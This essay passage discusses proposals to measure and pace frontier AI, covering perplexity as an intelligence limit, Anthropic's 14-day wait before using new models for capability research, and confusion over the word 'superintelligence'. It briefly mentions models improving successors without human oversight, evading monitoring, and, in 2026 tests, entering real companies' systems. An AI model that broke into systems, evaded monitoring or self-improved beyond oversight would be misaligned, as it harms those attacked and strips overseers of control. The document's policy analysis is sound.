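Here *N* is the number of tokens and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct one. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/32. Their product is 1/512, and the cube root of that, their geometric mean, is 1/8. The perplexity is the reciprocal, 8, so the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

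Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for this measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that modern AI methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a system to predict (or, equivalently, compress) an enormous amount of text, and that progress at prediction is therefore central to progress in AI.

Pachocki also published OpenAI's scores, as logarithms of perplexity. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.7. If these are natural logarithms, the three models' perplexities are roughly 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1, and the range he expects is around 2.0. The step from GPT-4 to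 groundbreaking mathematics was therefore a small change in the score, and nobody could have known in advance what it would bring. Eliezer Yudkowsky said that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score.

That is a serious problem for a limit meant to compare AI with people. A score of 0.7 ranks a model against other models, but it doesn't show how much smarter the model is than a chemist or a judge. OpenAI would need other tests to convert "this much smarter than people" into a perplexity score, and new tests whenever the relationship between the two changed.

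### Objections to perplexity

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the figures but points out that companies divide text into tokens differently. If another model split the same text into nine short tokens and gave the whole text the same probability of 1/512, its perplexity would be 2 instead of 8, although it had predicted the text equally well. Mowshowitz thinks comparisons within one family of models would still be useful. He also reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve could be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI concedes that it tested on only a small amount of text.

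The other problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems and completing tasks. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's scores hardly changed over the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when most of the company's progress came from this later stage. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's score would have restricted very little of that progress.

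Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss (the logarithm of perplexity) an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. A Japanese news report, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), summarises them.

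The first is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan's examples compare it with an index of overall capability, on which higher is better:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 have almost the same loss as GPT-4o but score far higher on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

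Kaplan's second objection is that a company could change its score by adjusting how it trains a model or formats the test. His third is that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to make progress. The third objection is the most important because, if it is right, the limit could do harm, whereas the problems raised by the other two would only make the limit less effective.

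OpenAI had anticipated part of the first. Pachocki acknowledges in his post that step-by-step reasoning doesn't lower perplexity, and Kaplan describes the proposal as basing limits on loss "and other measurements". The two companies may therefore disagree less than the exchange suggests, depending on what the other measurements are.

Perplexity can rank two models wrongly even when both answer the same questions in the same format. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the more accurate model doesn't always get the better score, because perplexity also depends on confidence. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 60% each time, so it gets all ten right and has a perplexity of about 1.67. The second gives the right answer 99% on nine questions and 40% on the last, so it gets one wrong but has a lower,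 and therefore better, perplexity of about 1.11.

Kaplan and OpenAI also want a measure for somewhat different purposes. Altman and Brockman want to limit how far AI gets ahead of people. Kaplan judges loss as a measure by whether it would help avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Kaplan would combine several measures, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. None of these three measures compares AI's intelligence with a person's.

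### Anthropic's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei commits Anthropic to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait, which he calls an experiment, is the same however capable the model is. In the passage Reece quotes, Amodei argues that even a short delay would prevent the "tightest version" of the loop, in which a new model starts improving the next one immediately, and would give researchers more time to study the new model first.

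Anthropic's own wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants governments to require, which *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) gives as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's wait could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (The Straits Times, 2026).

To illustrate what such waits could achieve, suppose a new model can build its successor in 10 days, each successor inherits its predecessor's faults, and people need 55 days to find a fault.

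| Wait | Time per generation | Successors built before people find the fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 days | 5 |
| 14 days | 24 days | 2 |
| 60 days | 70 days | 0 |

In this case, a two-week wait prevents three of the five faulty successors, and a 60-day wait prevents all five. The real effect on the pace of development would be smaller, because Amodei's rule applies only to the new model. Older models and human researchers could keep working on the successor during the wait.

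Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's commitment hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow down to 50 km/h. He now thinks 85 km/h would have been a more accurate figure for the proposal, and that the driver has to stop. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach the capabilities he fears, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks.

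Six 90-day waits would still total only about 18 months. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because the AI Futures Project doesn't think researchers are within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI. Lifland concludes that such a long slowdown probably requires an international agreement, since the United States isn't many years ahead of China. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first.

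They disagree about China and about how hard the technical problem is, but the two risk arguments also imply different amounts of delay. If the only danger is speed, a laboratory needs enough time to check each model before using it to help build the next. If people can't control anything far more capable than themselves, a laboratory could check every model carefully and still end up with a machine that people can't control. Delay would then help only if researchers used the time to find a way to control such a machine, or if governments used it to agree not to build one.

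A limit on capability has the opposite weakness. It would stop a slow, well-monitored laboratory from building a system too far above human ability, but a fast self-improvement loop might pass the limit between inspections. The two companies' proposals would therefore work better together, and neither company treats its own as complete.

Meta's leaders have suggested a third approach, which also targets speed. According to Wang, Mark Zuckerberg has called on all laboratories, including Meta's, to use the vast majority of their computing power to serve people and customers instead of pursuing recursive self-improvement. In the growth model of a closed loop, cutting the chips available for research to a tenth would make every doubling take ten times as long. A company could easily make this promise and just as easily break it quietly, which is a good reason to publish figures on computing power,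 as Anthropic proposes.

### Products, minds and hype

Loose use of "superintelligence" can make a claim about a product sound like a claim about an uncontrollable mind. In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) tried to prevent this confusion by saying that Microsoft's project is about avoiding "an unbounded entity with total autonomy". Someone who hears only that Microsoft is building superintelligence will probably imagine such an entity.

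Meta's statements are harder to reconcile. In August 2026, Zuckerberg wrote that the best path to a good future was "delivering superintelligence to everyone". Three months later, Wang said he could hardly imagine people controlling a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they were. The statements are consistent if Zuckerberg means a very good personal assistant and Wang means a machine far smarter than people, but readers can't tell this from the word alone.

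A remark by Elon Musk shows how the US government's renaming of AI adds to the confusion. After a SpaceX landing, Musk wrote that the company had not used AI for it but would be using "a lot of SI in the future". Giella, who defines superintelligence as AI with an intellect beyond human capability, takes "SI" to mean superintelligence and describes the post as a boast about SpaceX's capabilities in it. Musk may simply have been using the government's new name for AI, in which case Giella mistook a remark about using more software in spaceflight for a claim about superhuman intelligence.

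Campaigners can cause a similar confusion by switching between "AI" and "superintelligence". The headline claim of ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* is that top experts consider AI an extinction risk on par with nuclear war. The next line proposes prohibiting superintelligent AI to prevent this. A reader who missed the change of term could think the experts meant existing chatbots.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss superintelligence as hype and assume that current AI must be fairly harmless. Scepticism about the companies is reasonable. Conitzer points out that some will probably soon sell shares at very high valuations, although he wonders whether any company would advertise how much damage its product can do. He also finds the direct evidence for recursive self-improvement limited. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It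 did so smoothly after a single prompt and then found some improvements, but the new model was far less capable than the system that built it.

How superintelligence is defined does not affect whether current AI is dangerous. During tests in 2026, models from several developers entered real companies' systems, although the models met neither the capability nor the self-improvement criterion. Conitzer considers it undeniable that today's AI poses a significant cybersecurity risk, but thinks people can reasonably disagree about how much blame belongs to those who instruct the models and set up their environments.

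The same mistake can affect regulation. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* contrasts the view that AI is a normal technology with one that involves superintelligence. It recommends "minimal additional regulatory burdens" for most developers and almost all uses of AI at around today's level. There are good reasons not to require licenses for low-risk systems such as spam filters, but a regulator who reserved all strict rules for superintelligence would have had none to apply to the models that broke into those companies.

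### Asking the public

A poll on banning "superintelligence" is hard to interpret because respondents may understand the word differently. One person might say yes because they fear a machine far more capable than people, and another because they fear AI that improves itself. Both would give the same answer even though they would support different laws.

A pollster could separate the two dangers by asking about each without using the word "superintelligence". The pollster could ask one group of respondents whether the government should ban AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, and a second group whether it should ban AI that designs and trains its successors without human direction. A third group could be asked about banning "superintelligence", with no description. Comparing the answers would show which description people had in mind, or whether the word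 changed their answers in some other way.

The votes President Trump held on the name in September 2026 don't show whether Americans want to limit the technology, because the voters were self-selected and were only picking a name. Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) reports that he offered his followers "Superior Intelligence", "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence". "Superior" won with about 41% on both Truth Social and X, from more than 290,000 votes in all. Days later he announced the name "Super Intelligence", which had not been an option.
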